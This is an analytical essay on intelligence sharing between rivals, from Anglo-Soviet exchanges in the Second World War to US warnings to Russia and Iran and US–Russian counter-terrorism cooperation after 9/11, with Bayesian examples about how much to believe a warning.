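These examples come from officials who wanted states to send more data, and nobody can say how many attacks the data prevented. Counts of names and terabytes measure only how much data was submitted. *Counter-terrorism & the intelligence network in Europe* (Cross, 2023) is more positive about the field as a whole, describing it as reaching "a new level of maturity". It credits a closer network of intelligence professionals, which would suggest that the databases were not the main cause of the improvement.

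The most serious documented objection concerns privacy. In 2018 the Dutch intelligence watchdog, the CTIVD, examined how the country's civilian service exchanged data on suspected jihadists through the CTG. Its *Review report 56 on the exchange of personal data on alleged jihadists* found insufficient safeguards for the people concerned and warned that the exchange could not lawfully continue without better ones. The CTG's loose structure appeals to intelligence services, but it also makes it hard to say who is responsible for an error in a shared file.

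Wrong matches become more likely as officials run more searches. Suppose police check a million people, including 100 suspects, and the system catches 99 of the suspects but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other people. Officers would get about 1,100 hits, and roughly 1,000 of those would be for innocent people. Looser matching would catch more people who use false names, as Amri did, but it would also flag more innocent travellers, and an officer would need time to check each hit.

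## Sharing with a rival against a common enemy, 1941–1945

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and within a week Britain began sending intelligence to Moscow. Only fifteen months earlier, the Chiefs of Staff, who headed Britain's armed forces, had been studying a possible war with the Soviet Union, as Searle recounts in *Uneasy Intelligence Collaboration, Genuine Ill Will, with an Admixture of Ideology*.

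Historians disagree about how much intelligence the Western Allies and Moscow shared. Bradley F. Smith argued in *Sharing Secrets with Stalin* (1996) that the exchange was extensive and lasted until the final days of the war, according to Kirkus Reviews' *How the Allies Traded Intelligence, 1941-1945*. By contrast, John Deane, the general who headed the US military mission in Moscow from 1943 to 1945, reported in his memoir *The Strange Alliance* that the Soviets behaved as allies only when it suited them, according to Time's *Exasperation in Moscow*.

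Both had good evidence, because the Soviets told their allies a fair amount about the Germans and very little about themselves. But according to a review of *Sharing Secrets with Stalin*, Smith had no access to Russian archives. Most of what is known about the exchange comes from British and American officers, many of whom disliked the posting.

### Comparing notes on the German army

British planners expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union quickly and thought a military mission in Moscow would be useful mainly for gathering intelligence while the fighting lasted. The mission was at work by the end of June 1941. The Soviets made its army officers deal with a single liaison office, the Otdel, which kept them away from the General Staff.

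The two sides met regularly to discuss the German order of battle, meaning the enemy's units, their strength and their locations. The Soviets also supplied captured German weapons. Colonel Kenneth Exham, who ran the army section, found the Soviets cooperative about the enemy but unwilling to discuss their own plans, positions or reserves (Folly, 2021, *‘They treat us with scant respect’*).

The Soviets shared more when the British were fighting well. In autumn 1942 Britain postponed the Arctic convoys that carried supplies to the Soviet Union, and the Otdel became less helpful. After the British victory at El Alamein and the Allied landings in North Africa that November, it became more forthcoming at once, and Exham wrote of feeling "6 inches taller". By mid-December the Allied advance had slowed and the improvement was over. The Soviets seem to have treated intelligence partly as a return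 for military help, which fits the bargaining explanation of sharing better than one based on trust.

### Trading codes and documents

Signals intelligence was more sensitive, so the British began with some of the least valuable material. In late 1941 Squadron Leader G. R. Scott-Farnie went to Moscow with information on the simple three-letter codes the German air force used for tactical messages, Aldrich writes in *GCHQ*. Scott-Farnie found that Soviet officers put little faith in anything without a captured document to support it, and that they exchanged documents "on an eye for an eye basis". Bletchley Park then sent Edward Crankshaw, an army signals intelligence officer, with more documents to swap.

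Swapping documents works well for two sides that distrust each other. A captured document is easier to check than an agent's report, and a side that feels cheated can stop after one exchange without losing much.

The British had less success getting the Soviets to share weather reports. They were already breaking five Soviet weather codes in 1940, according to Peterson's *Before BOURBON*, a declassified history of British and American work on Soviet communications. In July 1941 a British official thought it "a pity" to spend time on a friendly country's cipher when Moscow could hand it over, but Moscow did not. Talks continued into 1942, when the Soviets asked about British success against high-level German ciphers and the British backed away.

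The two navies cooperated better, because both wanted the convoys to arrive. The Soviets let the Royal Navy run a small listening post at Polyarnoe, near the port of Murmansk. It intercepted German naval signals, including some about the battleship *Tirpitz*, and by one account 60% of what it collected was not picked up by any other station. But the British worried that the Germans, who were reading some Soviet ciphers, would find out about the cooperation. The post closed in 1944.

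In June 1943 the Soviets captured a German air force code and a naval Enigma, the machine the German armed forces used to encipher many of their messages. British experts went to Murmansk to discuss how to use them, according to Gilbert (2011), Churchill's official biographer. The British later gave the Soviets another captured Enigma with instructions. This gave the Soviets only part of what they needed to read the messages. They also needed the machine's settings, which the Germans changed daily.

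### How the British disguised their decrypts

Bletchley Park was breaking a great deal of Enigma traffic by 1941, and the British called the resulting intelligence Ultra. Two days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, asked Churchill whether to send summaries of decrypts about the eastern front to Moscow without revealing their source. Churchill agreed, "providing no risks are run". The summaries went in cipher to the British mission in Moscow, where a liaison officer took them to Soviet military intelligence.

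A decrypt from July 1941 shows how the sanitising worked. It gave the next day's German operations around Smolensk, including plans to stop Soviet troops withdrawing and to bomb the railways behind them. Churchill was pressing for Moscow to get as much of this material as possible, but Menzies objected that no spy could have obtained such a plan in time, so the message would reveal its real source. The War Office therefore mixed the gist with other material.

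The British also told the Soviets about an invented source, a well-placed agent in Berlin who occasionally saw operational plans. Menzies believed that the Soviets accepted this story. He refused to identify German units in detail, because a list of them would have looked much more like codebreaking than one agent's work.

Sanitising protected Ultra but made the warnings less convincing. By 1942 Bletchley Park knew that the Germans were reading many Soviet military messages, because it had broken the Enigma cipher they used to report on those messages to Berlin. British officials argued over whether they could warn Moscow without revealing how they knew. In August 1942 Crankshaw finally told the Soviets that their ciphers were insecure but only hinted at the evidence, and they did not accept it. The warning was true, and acting on it could have saved Soviet lives. But, as in Jensen's case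 without verification, Crankshaw could not prove it without exposing Ultra.

### The warnings before Kursk

In spring 1943 the Germans planned an operation called Citadel to cut off a large bulge in the Soviet front line around Kursk. Bletchley Park's most detailed early evidence of the plan was a message from Field Marshal Maximilian von Weichs describing what the Germans knew about the Soviet forces there. Copeland explains in *Colossus* that the Germans sent it in a teleprinter cipher the British called Tunny, which carried the highest-grade intelligence.

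Gilbert writes that Churchill made sure this information reached Moscow two months before the battle, along with estimates of the German divisions' strength. The Soviets also obtained the message itself. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Germany Army in the East Late 1942 Mid 1943 Part III* (2021), two Russian accounts published after the Soviet Union collapsed say that Stalin's war cabinet, the State Defence Committee, received a translation from Soviet intelligence in London. The source was probably John Cairncross, a Soviet agent at Bletchley Park. Most of these dates come from the same article.

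| Date in 1943 | Event |
|---|---|
| Third week of March | German air force messages that Bletchley Park decrypts show tank divisions moving on the central part of the front |
| 8 April | Marshal Georgy Zhukov proposes a plan for the battle to Stalin |
| 12 April | Stalin approves the plan |
| 13 April | A German air force message uses the codename Citadel |
| 25 April | Bletchley Park decrypts the Weichs message |
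| 7 May | The State Defence Committee receives the spies' copy |
| 5 July | The Germans attack |

Stalin made his main decision, to wait behind strong defences and let the Germans attack first, before the British had decrypted the Weichs message, so neither the official warning based on it nor the stolen copy can explain that decision. British reports from March could have played a part if they reached Moscow quickly, but Zhukov also had Soviet reconnaissance and partisans watching the railways. A letter to The New York Review of Books also objected to the idea that Cairncross's information had decided the battle.

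The Weichs message was still useful for planning because Soviet commanders who knew what the Germans had learned about their positions could move troops to places where the Germans did not expect them. Cairncross also supplied details of the new German Tiger tank, though the Soviets had captured several and were testing shells against their armour by the end of April.

The stolen copy was better evidence than the official version, because it gave the original wording and showed that the British had broken Tunny. Aldrich argues that Moscow also took Cairncross's material more seriously because it was stolen, and that Stalin would have distrusted the same intelligence if the British had given it to him. But each time a stolen decrypt matched an official warning, Soviet analysts had some reason to believe the next warning, even if they did not believe in the agent in Berlin.

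It is still unclear how Moscow knew when the attack would come. On 2 July it told its commanders to expect the Germans between 3 and 6 July. Hitler had given his generals their final orders at most about 15 hours earlier. Soviet codebreakers could not read Enigma until the end of the war, according to Military Review's *Operation Ultra*, but a sudden increase in German radio traffic may have been enough to warn them.

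### What each side hid

The British did not tell the Soviets that they were breaking Enigma and Tunny, but Soviet agents did. Besides Cairncross, these agents included Anthony Blunt, who dealt with Bletchley Park on behalf of MI5, and Kim Philby, who worked for MI6. Aldrich calls Bletchley's long debate about what to tell Moscow "academic".

The British disguised the source of their decrypts to hide it from Germany as well as from Stalin. If a Soviet general had repeated an undisguised decrypt in a message that the Germans could read, the Germans might have realised that their ciphers were broken and changed them. The disguise reduced that risk even though Soviet intelligence had seen through it.

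The United States and Britain also tried to keep the atomic bomb secret from Moscow, and again failed. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. By then, Soviet agents, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had been reporting on the project for years. The Western governments had less reason to share this secret than their warnings about the German army, because a Soviet bomb would not have come in time to help defeat Germany and could have threatened them afterwards.

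The Western Allies also spied on the Soviet Union. The official history of British intelligence says that Churchill ordered work on Soviet ciphers to stop in June 1941, but Aldrich found that it never stopped completely. That October, British intelligence chiefs discussed expanding a codebreaking unit in India that was working on Soviet, Persian and Afghan messages. The US Army had five analysts working on Soviet messages in early 1943 and 25 by January 1944. One of their main sources was a telegraph line between Washington and Alaska that the Americans secretly tapped while letting the Soviet government use it.

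### The quarrel over one-way traffic

By early 1943 many British commanders believed that they gave the Soviets intelligence and got nothing back. The immediate cause was a report by Rear Admiral Geoffrey Miles, then head of the mission, which Folly shows they had misread. Miles reported a good exchange of information about the enemy and complained mainly about Soviet secrecy and about visas, mail and rude officials.

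The Chiefs of Staff decided to bargain harder. They wanted Sir Henry Tizard, who was due to lead a scientific mission to Moscow, to stop giving the Soviets information if they offered nothing in return. The War Cabinet left the decision to Tizard, who then fell ill, and the trip was postponed.

Miles's successor, Lieutenant-General Giffard Martel, arrived in April believing that the Soviets respected toughness. On a visit to the front in May, Martel demanded to see the half of a map that a Soviet commander had covered with paper, and the commander uncovered it. Searle counts this among Martel's real successes. Folly gives more weight to the timing, since the Allies were just then capturing about 250,000 Axis troops in Tunisia. Folly's explanation is more convincing, because toughness failed later in the year, when senior Soviet generals stopped seeing Martel.

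British military intelligence found a "very satisfactory flow of information" from the mission between July and October, although Martel told London that relations were bad. His complaint about unequal access was fairer. In the second half of 1943, Soviet officers in Britain made 60 visits to military units and bases and more than 100 to arms factories, while Martel did not get another visit to the front.

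Sir Alan Brooke, head of the British Army, told Martel that good relations mattered more than better intelligence while the Soviets were fighting so successfully. Brooke recalled him in January 1944. London's reluctance to retaliate, which Bock also found, left Martel little to bargain with. The Soviets could also always reply that a fair exchange would require Britain to do an equal share of the fighting.

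The demand for reciprocity did stop some of the exchanges on codes, which mattered less to the Red Army's survival. After Crankshaw left Moscow in February 1943, the director of Bletchley Park was willing to continue the relationship only if it was "a solid gain for us". The Soviets were winning by then and also seemed to feel little need for it. A year later London decided against a visit by Soviet cipher experts.

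Britain also turned down a chance to cooperate more closely. In summer 1944 Stalin suggested that the Allies form a military committee in Moscow, and the mission's new head, Lieutenant-General Brocas Burrows, initially supported the idea. But the Chiefs of Staff were "wholly opposed". Burrows had warned them that the Soviets would probably use the committee to learn about British and American plans in advance.

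### After the enemy was beaten

British signals liaison with the Soviets had effectively collapsed by 1945, so if Smith is right that sharing lasted until the final days of the war, it must have included little British signals intelligence by then. On 23 May 1945, fifteen days after Germany's surrender took effect, the British armed services received orders to provide 643 radio sets to intercept Soviet messages. By August, when Britain and the United States began a joint attack on Soviet ciphers, the US Army had about 75 people working on them.

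The war against Japan briefly gave the Allies another reason to share. On 1 August the Chiefs of Staff told the mission that, if the Soviet Union joined the war, the mission could give it intelligence on Japanese forces in Britain's areas of responsibility, but should not volunteer anything about British equipment, plans or forces. The Soviet Union declared war a week later, but the mission's war diary has no entries for that month, and the mission closed in September.

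American codebreakers had deciphered messages showing that Japan wanted Soviet help in negotiating peace, and Peterson says they already distrusted Stalin because he had not revealed this at Potsdam. But Truman's diary records that Stalin did mention it. Spying on an ally can expose lies, but it can also make an honest ally look dishonest to codebreakers who don't know what the leaders have told each other.

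Having a common enemy made it worthwhile to share intelligence about Germany, even with a partner that might misuse it. It did much less to change what the two sides would reveal about themselves, and they kept spying on each other. In repeated-game terms, the common enemy raised the value of sharing during the war but gave neither side much reason to expect a long relationship.

### Iranian help against the Taliban

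Iran and the United States shared an enemy, the Taliban, for a much shorter time in 2001. Iran had nearly gone to war with the Taliban in 1998, after Taliban fighters killed Iranian diplomats in Afghanistan, and it supported the Afghan forces that the United States was about to help. American and Iranian diplomats met quietly in Geneva in the autumn of 2001. Ryan Crocker, one of the Americans, later recalled that an Iranian official gave them a map of Taliban positions and advised them what to bomb first.

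Most public information about these talks comes from diplomats' recollections, so it is hard to tell how much the map helped. Like the Soviet briefings on the German army, the map concerned the enemy and revealed little about the state that supplied it. The goodwill did not last. In January 2002, less than two months after the Taliban lost Kandahar, their last major city, President George W. Bush included Iran in an "axis of evil". Some meetings continued into 2003, but the two governments never established a lasting exchange of intelligence on Afghanistan. The Taliban had not been beaten, and they retook Kabul in 2021.

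## Warnings from rivals and why governments discount them

Even rivals that don't regularly share intelligence sometimes warn each other of an attack. The sender hands over one sanitised report, and the recipient doesn't have to reveal anything in return, or even reply. The hard part is getting the recipient to believe the warning.

The sender first has to decide whether the hoped-for benefit, such as saving lives, justifies the risk to its sources. It then sanitises the report to protect them and chooses a channel, such as an embassy, an intelligence officer posted to the recipient's capital or a third country. The recipient sees only the sanitised report and will want to know why a rival is helping. Sanitising makes the sender's motive harder to judge, as the British found in 1942 when they told Moscow that its ciphers were insecure but would not say how they knew.

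### When American agencies have to warn

American officials are not entirely free to withhold a warning. ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, a directive that James Clapper signed in July 2015 as director of national intelligence, applies when an agency obtains "credible and specific" information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency must then warn the intended victims or the people responsible for protecting them. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and buildings as well as people, so it applies to a plot against a concert hall in Moscow. The principle goes back at least several decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015).

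An agency can waive the duty to warn if, for example, the victims already know about the threat or are in danger only because they are fighting in an armed conflict. It can also stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger its own sources or those of a foreign service that supplied the intelligence. The senior officer who decides on waivers should not also judge whether the information is good enough for a warning. If no waiver applies, officials have to settle doubts in favour of warning.

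The directive therefore reverses the usual American presumption against sharing. But its waivers leave a lot of discretion, and victims have no right to enforce it in court.

Agencies send the warning as a tearline where possible, meaning a version that leaves out sources and methods. An agency may deliver it anonymously if nothing else would protect its sources, though anonymous tips are the easiest to dismiss.

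### How much to believe a rival

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why the same warning can be much weaker evidence when it comes from a rival than when it comes from an ally. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance that terrorists will attack its capital this month. If an attack is coming, a rival will send a warning 80% of the time. If no attack is coming, the rival will still send one 30% of the time, because it has made a mistake or wants to cause alarm. Once a warning arrives, the chance of an attack is

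(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.3) = 0.016 / 0.31 ≈ 5%.

Now suppose an ally is no better at spotting real attacks but sends a warning in only 2% of the cases where no attack is coming. After its warning, the chance is

0.016 / (0.016 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 45%.

The whole difference comes from the false alarms, so a government that discounts a rival's warning may be reasoning correctly.

Details that the recipient can check close much of the gap. Suppose the warning gives the address of a flat where the plotters keep explosives. Police who search the flat have a 70% chance of finding explosives if the plot is real (the plotters may have moved them) and a 1% chance if it isn't.

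| | Chance of an attack after a rival's warning | Chance of an attack after an ally's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone checks | 5% | 45% |
| Police find explosives | 79% | 98% |
| Police find nothing | 2% | 20% |

A detail makes a warning more credible only if a false warning would probably get it wrong. Naming a famous concert hall adds little, because anyone can do it and the hall exists whether or not the warning is true. The correct address of a bomb factory is much harder to invent, but it is also more likely to reveal the sender's source. A rival therefore has to take a greater risk of exposing its sources than an ally does to be believed.

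Even a 5% chance of an attack can justify cheap precautions. Suppose extra guards cost 1, an attack would do 100 in damage, and the guards would halve that damage. At 5% the guards save 2.5 on average, more than they cost, while at the original 2% they only break even. Mobilising an army is much harder to justify at 5%, because it is expensive and could provoke the war it was meant to prevent.

The recipient will judge the chance of a false alarm largely by what the sender gains if the recipient acts. A government that acts on a terrorism warning is mostly protecting its own people, which does little for a rival. A warning about another state's plans is more suspect, because acting on it may mean turning against that state.

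### Two American tips to Russia

In 2017 the CIA told Russia about a plot to bomb Kazan Cathedral and other crowded places in St Petersburg. The FSB, Russia's security service, detained seven people and said they had planned attacks for 16 December. On 17 December Putin called Trump to thank the CIA. According to the Kremlin's account, carried by the state news agency TASS, Putin said the tip had been enough to find and arrest the plotters. He also promised that Russia would "swiftly and unconditionally" share anything it learned about threats to Americans.

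The White House gave much the same account in The American Presidency Project's *Readout of President Donald J. Trump's Call with President Vladimir Putin* (2017). Both presidents wanted to show that their countries could work together, so they may have exaggerated what the tip achieved. But Putin had little reason to credit the CIA with arrests that the FSB could have claimed as its own. Russia used the tip even though relations were already bad after its annexation of Crimea and its interference in the 2016 American election. In 2019, Putin thanked Washington for help against another St Petersburg plot.

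In March 2024 the CIA's Moscow station warned Russia that the Islamic State was preparing an attack. Anonymous American officials told The Washington Post that the warning named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow, as a potential target. On 7 March the US embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid large gatherings, "to include concerts", for the next 48 hours, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Embassy in Moscow Warns of 'Imminent' Terrorist Attack* (2024). Gunmen attacked the hall on 22 March and killed 144 people.

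Three days before the attack, Putin told FSB officers that such Western warnings were "outright blackmail" meant to "intimidate and destabilize our society". Peter Neumann, a terrorism researcher at King's College London quoted in DW's *Moscow attack* (2024), concluded that Putin had not taken the warning seriously at all.

The FSB may have been less dismissive. One American official told the Post that the warning also covered a plan to attack a synagogue, and on 7 March the FSB announced that it had stopped such an attack in Moscow. The Post says the United States had passed on its information the day before. *On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow* (Brucker, 2024), an official American statement, puts both the private warning and the public alert a day later. If that is right, the FSB may have acted before it heard from the CIA. The Post's dates look more reliable, because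 The Moscow Times also dates the embassy's alert to 7 March. Even on the Post's dates, the FSB stopped the plot within a day of the warning, so it was probably already watching the plotters.

Security at the concert hall also improved for a time. A 15-year-old who worked in the cloakroom said that staff received instructions on what to do in an attack, and that the hall had stricter checks and trained dogs. Western officials thought that Russia lowered its guard when nothing happened, possibly because it decided the warning had been false (Barnes, 2024, *United States intelligence warning to Moscow named specific target of attack*). No extra security was in place on 22 March.

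Russia reasonably became less worried as the days passed, but it may have gone too far. A public alert may make terrorists wait, so a quiet weekend after one is weaker evidence of a false alarm. Brucker suggests that this alert could have deterred an attack on 8 March. Suppose the FSB had thought the warning 50% likely to be true, and that 80% of real plots of this kind would go ahead within the two days. Ignoring the alert's effect, the probability that the warning was true falls to about 17% after two quiet days. If the alert made half of the plotters who would have attacked in those two days postpone, the probability falls only to about 38%.

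Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said the American information was "too general" to identify the attackers. This excuse was convenient, but it may be partly true. Police can arrest plotters they can identify, as they did in 2017, but if they know only the target, they have to guard it until the danger passes. This warning also suggested the wrong dates. Neither government has published the contents of the 2017 tip, so it is unclear how much more specific it was.

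Specialised police reportedly took more than an hour to reach the hall, a delay that the warning's vagueness doesn't explain. The FSB was stretched, and at the meeting on 19 March Putin told its officers that their most important work was in Ukraine. Distrust of Washington probably made it easier for Russian officials to stop worrying about an attack on a concert hall, but they might have failed to prevent it even if the same warning had come from an ally.

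### The warning to Iran before Kerman

On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers killed at least 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman, at a ceremony for General Qassem Soleimani, whom an American drone strike had killed exactly four years before. The Islamic State claimed responsibility. An anonymous US official confirmed that Washington had privately warned Iran beforehand about what the group's Afghan branch was planning (Newsday, 2024).

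CBS News' *Biden administration warned Iran before terror attack that killed over 80* (2024) dates the warning to a week before the bombing, while Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) puts it slightly earlier. The United States and Iran have no diplomatic relations and usually send messages through other governments. They may have done so here, but the officials would not describe the channel.

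It is also unclear what Iran learned. The official's statement mentions only "a terrorist threat within Iranian borders", and a warning that vague would have been almost useless to the police in Kerman. Other unnamed officials told The Wall Street Journal that the intelligence was early enough and specific enough about the location that it could have helped Iran stop the attack. Those officials had an interest in showing that Washington had done its part.

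RFE/RL's *Iran Denies Report Of U.S. Tip-Off Ahead of Deadly Islamic State Attack* reports that Iran's state news agency quoted an unnamed diplomatic source who denied that any American warning had come before the bombing. A security source added that even if Washington had sent one, it would have done so only to protect itself from Iran's response. Iran blamed the United States and Israel for the bombing, and a government that believed this could have read an American warning as an attempt to create an alibi.

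Iran International notes that Soleimani's family and senior officials were absent from the graveside that day and suggests that the warning could explain their absence. If so, Iran believed the warning but used it badly. However, the outlet opposes the Iranian government, and the absences could have other explanations. The Kerman bombing is weak evidence about distrust because nobody outside the two governments knows whether a usable warning reached anyone who could have acted on it.

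### Russia's message about Tamerlan Tsarnaev

In March 2011 Russia's FSB also wrote to warn the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a young man living near Boston whose family came from the Caucasus. The FSB said that Tsarnaev and his mother followed radical Islam and that he was preparing to travel to Russia to join unnamed underground groups. The message gave two wrong dates of birth. On 15 April 2013, Tsarnaev and his brother set off two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people.

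The FBI followed up on the message even though it came from Moscow. An agent interviewed Tsarnaev and his parents and checked government records, and the FBI closed its assessment that June after finding no link to terrorism. It asked the FSB for more information but got none. In September the FSB sent much the same message to the CIA, which had Tsarnaev added to a terrorism watchlist. Tsarnaev spent about six months in Russia in 2012, and the FBI did not reopen the case when he came back.

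After the Boston bombing, the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, the CIA and the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security (2014) found that the agencies had "generally shared information and followed procedures appropriately", as quoted in The Hill's *Justice report avoids faulting agencies for Boston bombing*. They also thought that the FBI could have looked harder. According to AP's *Russia withheld intel before Boston attack*, they found that Russia had withheld some information until after the bombing, but said it was impossible to know whether anyone could have prevented the attack.

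The FSB was worried about attacks in Russia and did not mention a bomb in Boston, so its message was as much a request for help as a warning. Even an American agent who fully believed it would have been looking for a man about to leave the country. Vagueness and a lack of follow-up explain this failure better than distrust. But distrust may have affected what the FSB was willing to send, and the missing details might have given the FBI a reason to keep investigating.

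### Stalin before the German invasion

Stalin's response to the British in 1941 is the best-known example of a leader ignoring a rival's warning. At the end of March, British codebreakers read German orders moving three armoured divisions from Romania towards southern Poland. The Germans cancelled the move after a coup in Yugoslavia, which they then decided to invade. Churchill concluded that Hitler intended to attack the Soviet Union and had only postponed the attack.

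On 3 April Churchill wrote a short message to Stalin. He attributed the news to "a trusted agent", described the movements and left Stalin to work out what they meant. The ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, was reluctant to deliver it, partly because he had just sent the Soviets a longer warning of his own. A deputy foreign minister received it on 19 April. By then its facts were about three weeks old, and it contained neither a date for an invasion nor a direct statement that one was coming.

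Stalin had good reason to suspect Britain's motives, since Britain badly needed another country to fight Germany. Cripps had added to the suspicion the day before by telling the Soviets that Britain might be tempted to make peace with Hitler if the war dragged on. In May Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland on an unauthorised peace mission, and Moscow suspected a deal.

Stalin also rejected warnings from Soviet agents, so distrust of Britain was not the main problem. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, reported that Germany would attack. In mid-June a source in the German air ministry reported that preparations for the attack were complete, and Stalin called the source a "disinformer" in an obscene note on the report. The United States had given Moscow its own warning in March.

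There were also too many warnings, and they gave conflicting dates for the invasion, several of which passed without an attack. The Germans added to the confusion by spreading stories that their troops were in the east to prepare for an invasion of Britain, or to put pressure on Moscow before making demands. Soviet reconnaissance could confirm that the divisions were there, but such confirmation is of little use when the enemy has supplied an innocent explanation for their presence.

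Above all, Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not start a second war before finishing the one with Britain, and he feared that Soviet preparations would provoke a German attack. In Bayes' rule, a fixed belief like this lowers the probability of an attack that the recipient starts with, whereas distrust of the source raises the estimated rate of false alarms. If a government thinks the chance of an attack is one in a thousand, even a warning from the ally in the earlier example would raise it only to about 4%.

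### Telling China about Russia's plans

Over three months in the winter of 2021–22, Biden administration officials met senior Chinese officials half a dozen times, showed them intelligence on the Russian troops gathering around Ukraine and asked them to tell Moscow not to invade. The meetings began a few days after a video summit between Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, according to *U.S. officials repeatedly urged China to help avert war in Ukraine*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The first, at the Chinese embassy in Washington, lasted more than an hour and a half. The Americans argued that sanctions on Russia would also hurt China, and that China's reputation would suffer if its partner invaded.

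The Chinese ambassador, Qin Gang, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, replied each time that they did not expect an invasion. A senior American official said that after an exchange in December, China gave the information to Russia. China reportedly told Moscow that Washington was trying to divide the two countries and that China would not try to stop an invasion (Fromer, 2022, *US sought China's help to avoid Ukraine invasion*). The only public evidence for this is anonymous American officials' account of American intelligence. In its reply to The New York Times, the Chinese embassy mentioned only China's support for a political settlement.

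If China did pass the American information to Russia, the United States probably lost few secrets. CIA director William Burns had already confronted Russian officials with the same information at the start of November, and Washington had also briefed NATO. But the United States would have good reason to expect Moscow to learn anything else it told China about Russia.

China's scepticism may have been sincere. The United States would gain from a quarrel between China and Russia whether or not an invasion was coming, so China had reason to expect such a warning in either case. Chinese officials may instead have believed the Americans but not wanted to restrain Russia. In that case, professing disbelief was a polite way of refusing, and better evidence would not have changed their answer.

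American allies heard much the same warning, and many did not believe it either. French and German intelligence agencies thought the troops were a bluff to pressure Ukraine. Zelensky sent an official to a European capital to say the war scare was fake, according to Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders.

This was partly due to distrust. Several Europeans remembered the false intelligence behind the invasion of Iraq. The Americans also often hid the sources of their most sensitive material, and one foreign minister recalled them saying, "You have to take our word for it."

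Étienne de Poncins, then France's ambassador to Ukraine, said that France had the same information about Russian troops but disagreed about Putin's intentions. European services thought that Putin was broadly rational and that the Russian force was too small to hold a country where millions of people might resist. They correctly judged that the plan was likely to fail, but wrongly concluded that Putin would not try it. The Americans and British expected the invasion but wrongly assumed that Russia would win quickly.

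Britain was the ally most convinced by the American warning. It had seen most of what the United States had collected, and its own sources supported the same conclusion.

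## The United States and Russia after 9/11 and over Syria

The American tips about St Petersburg and Crocus City Hall were remnants of a much larger effort by the United States and Russia to share intelligence on terrorism regularly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both countries were soon disappointed with it. In 2015, when both air forces were operating over Syria, they set up a deconfliction line, a telephone link for preventing accidental clashes. It carried much less information than the earlier exchange but stayed open through worse disputes.

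### Russian help against the Taliban

Afghanistan was already an exception to the troubled relations between the United States and Russia before 2001 (Stepanova, 2012, *U.S.-Russia Cooperation on Afghanistan*). Both countries opposed the Taliban, and they had a joint working group on Afghanistan. The group held an extraordinary session in Moscow eight days after the 9/11 attacks, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-Russia Working Group on Afghanistan Joint Statement* (2001).

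George Beebe, a former CIA officer, recounts in *Russia's Impact on US National Interests* (2021) that Putin phoned President Bush two days before the 9/11 attacks to say that Russian intelligence saw signs of something "long in preparation" in Afghanistan. After the attacks, Putin overrode nearly all his senior advisers and offered the United States intelligence and logistical help.

The complaints had begun by 21 October 2001, when Putin told Bush that he had ordered Russia's services to share what they knew about the Taliban, but that Washington had been less open in return. Bush promised to look into it, according to Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026), which draws on transcripts that the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, obtained through a lawsuit.

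American participants disagree about how useful the Russian intelligence was. Beebe thinks it was valuable, and Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, called Russia "one of our best allies in terms of intelligence sharing". Paul Kolbe, another former CIA officer, says in *The Global War on Chechnya* (2021) that this "was just not true", and that Britain, France, Israel, Jordan, Morocco, Egypt and even Libya gave far more.

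They agree more about Russia's other help. Moscow let the United States use bases and airspace in Central Asia. Kolbe estimates that without this access, a 13-hour transport flight from Germany to Afghanistan would have taken two or three days. This help was also easier for Russia to give because it did not expose Russian sources.

### Disagreement over Chechnya and Georgia

In return for joining the Global War on Terror, Russia wanted Washington's help against the separatists it was fighting in Chechnya. One of Kolbe's colleagues joked that Russia was asking Washington to join the "Global War on Chechnya."

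In the October conversation, Bush asked whether Putin considered every Chechen a terrorist. Putin said he did not, but that all the fighters were terrorists and Osama bin Laden had trained them. Bush wanted to give moderate Chechens a chance to get rid of the radicals. Putin replied that Aslan Maskhadov, the separatist president, had only 200 to 300 people around him, according to OC Media's *Putin told Bush bin Laden was behind Chechen Wars, declassified documents show*.

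American officials distinguished Chechen separatists who avoided attacking civilians from terrorists who targeted them. This made sharing intelligence with Russia awkward, because a report on a Chechen commander could help Russia kill someone Washington saw as a possible negotiating partner. Britain and the Soviet Union did not face this problem in 1941 because they agreed that the German army was the enemy.

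Russian officials had their own grievance, because Western countries gave asylum to Chechen opposition figures and some private American groups funded the rebellion in Chechnya. Beebe reports that they asked how Americans would feel if Moscow let al-Qaeda members live and raise money in Russia.

The United States and Russia briefly seemed able to cooperate over Georgia. In June 2002 Bush and Putin agreed that terrorists in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge, near Chechnya, threatened both their countries, and Bush proposed a joint plan to deal with them. But Russia came to believe that the United States was training and equipping Chechen separatists there. Putin later claimed that Russian services had detected American intelligence officers in direct contact with North Caucasus fighters in Azerbaijan. By his account, reported by UPI (2015), Washington replied that it would maintain relations with all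 of the Russian opposition. Only Putin's account of these events is public, and "opposition" could refer to exiled politicians as well as armed fighters.

Each side also offered intelligence that the other did not much want. Neither country had good sources on the other's main targets. The Americans sent large amounts of finished analysis, which the Russians found nearly worthless because they wanted leads that would help them catch people. The Russians sent reports mostly about Chechens, and American officials came to think these were "more intended to influence than to inform", as Kolbe puts it. Russian sharing fell sharply after the Taliban lost Kabul.

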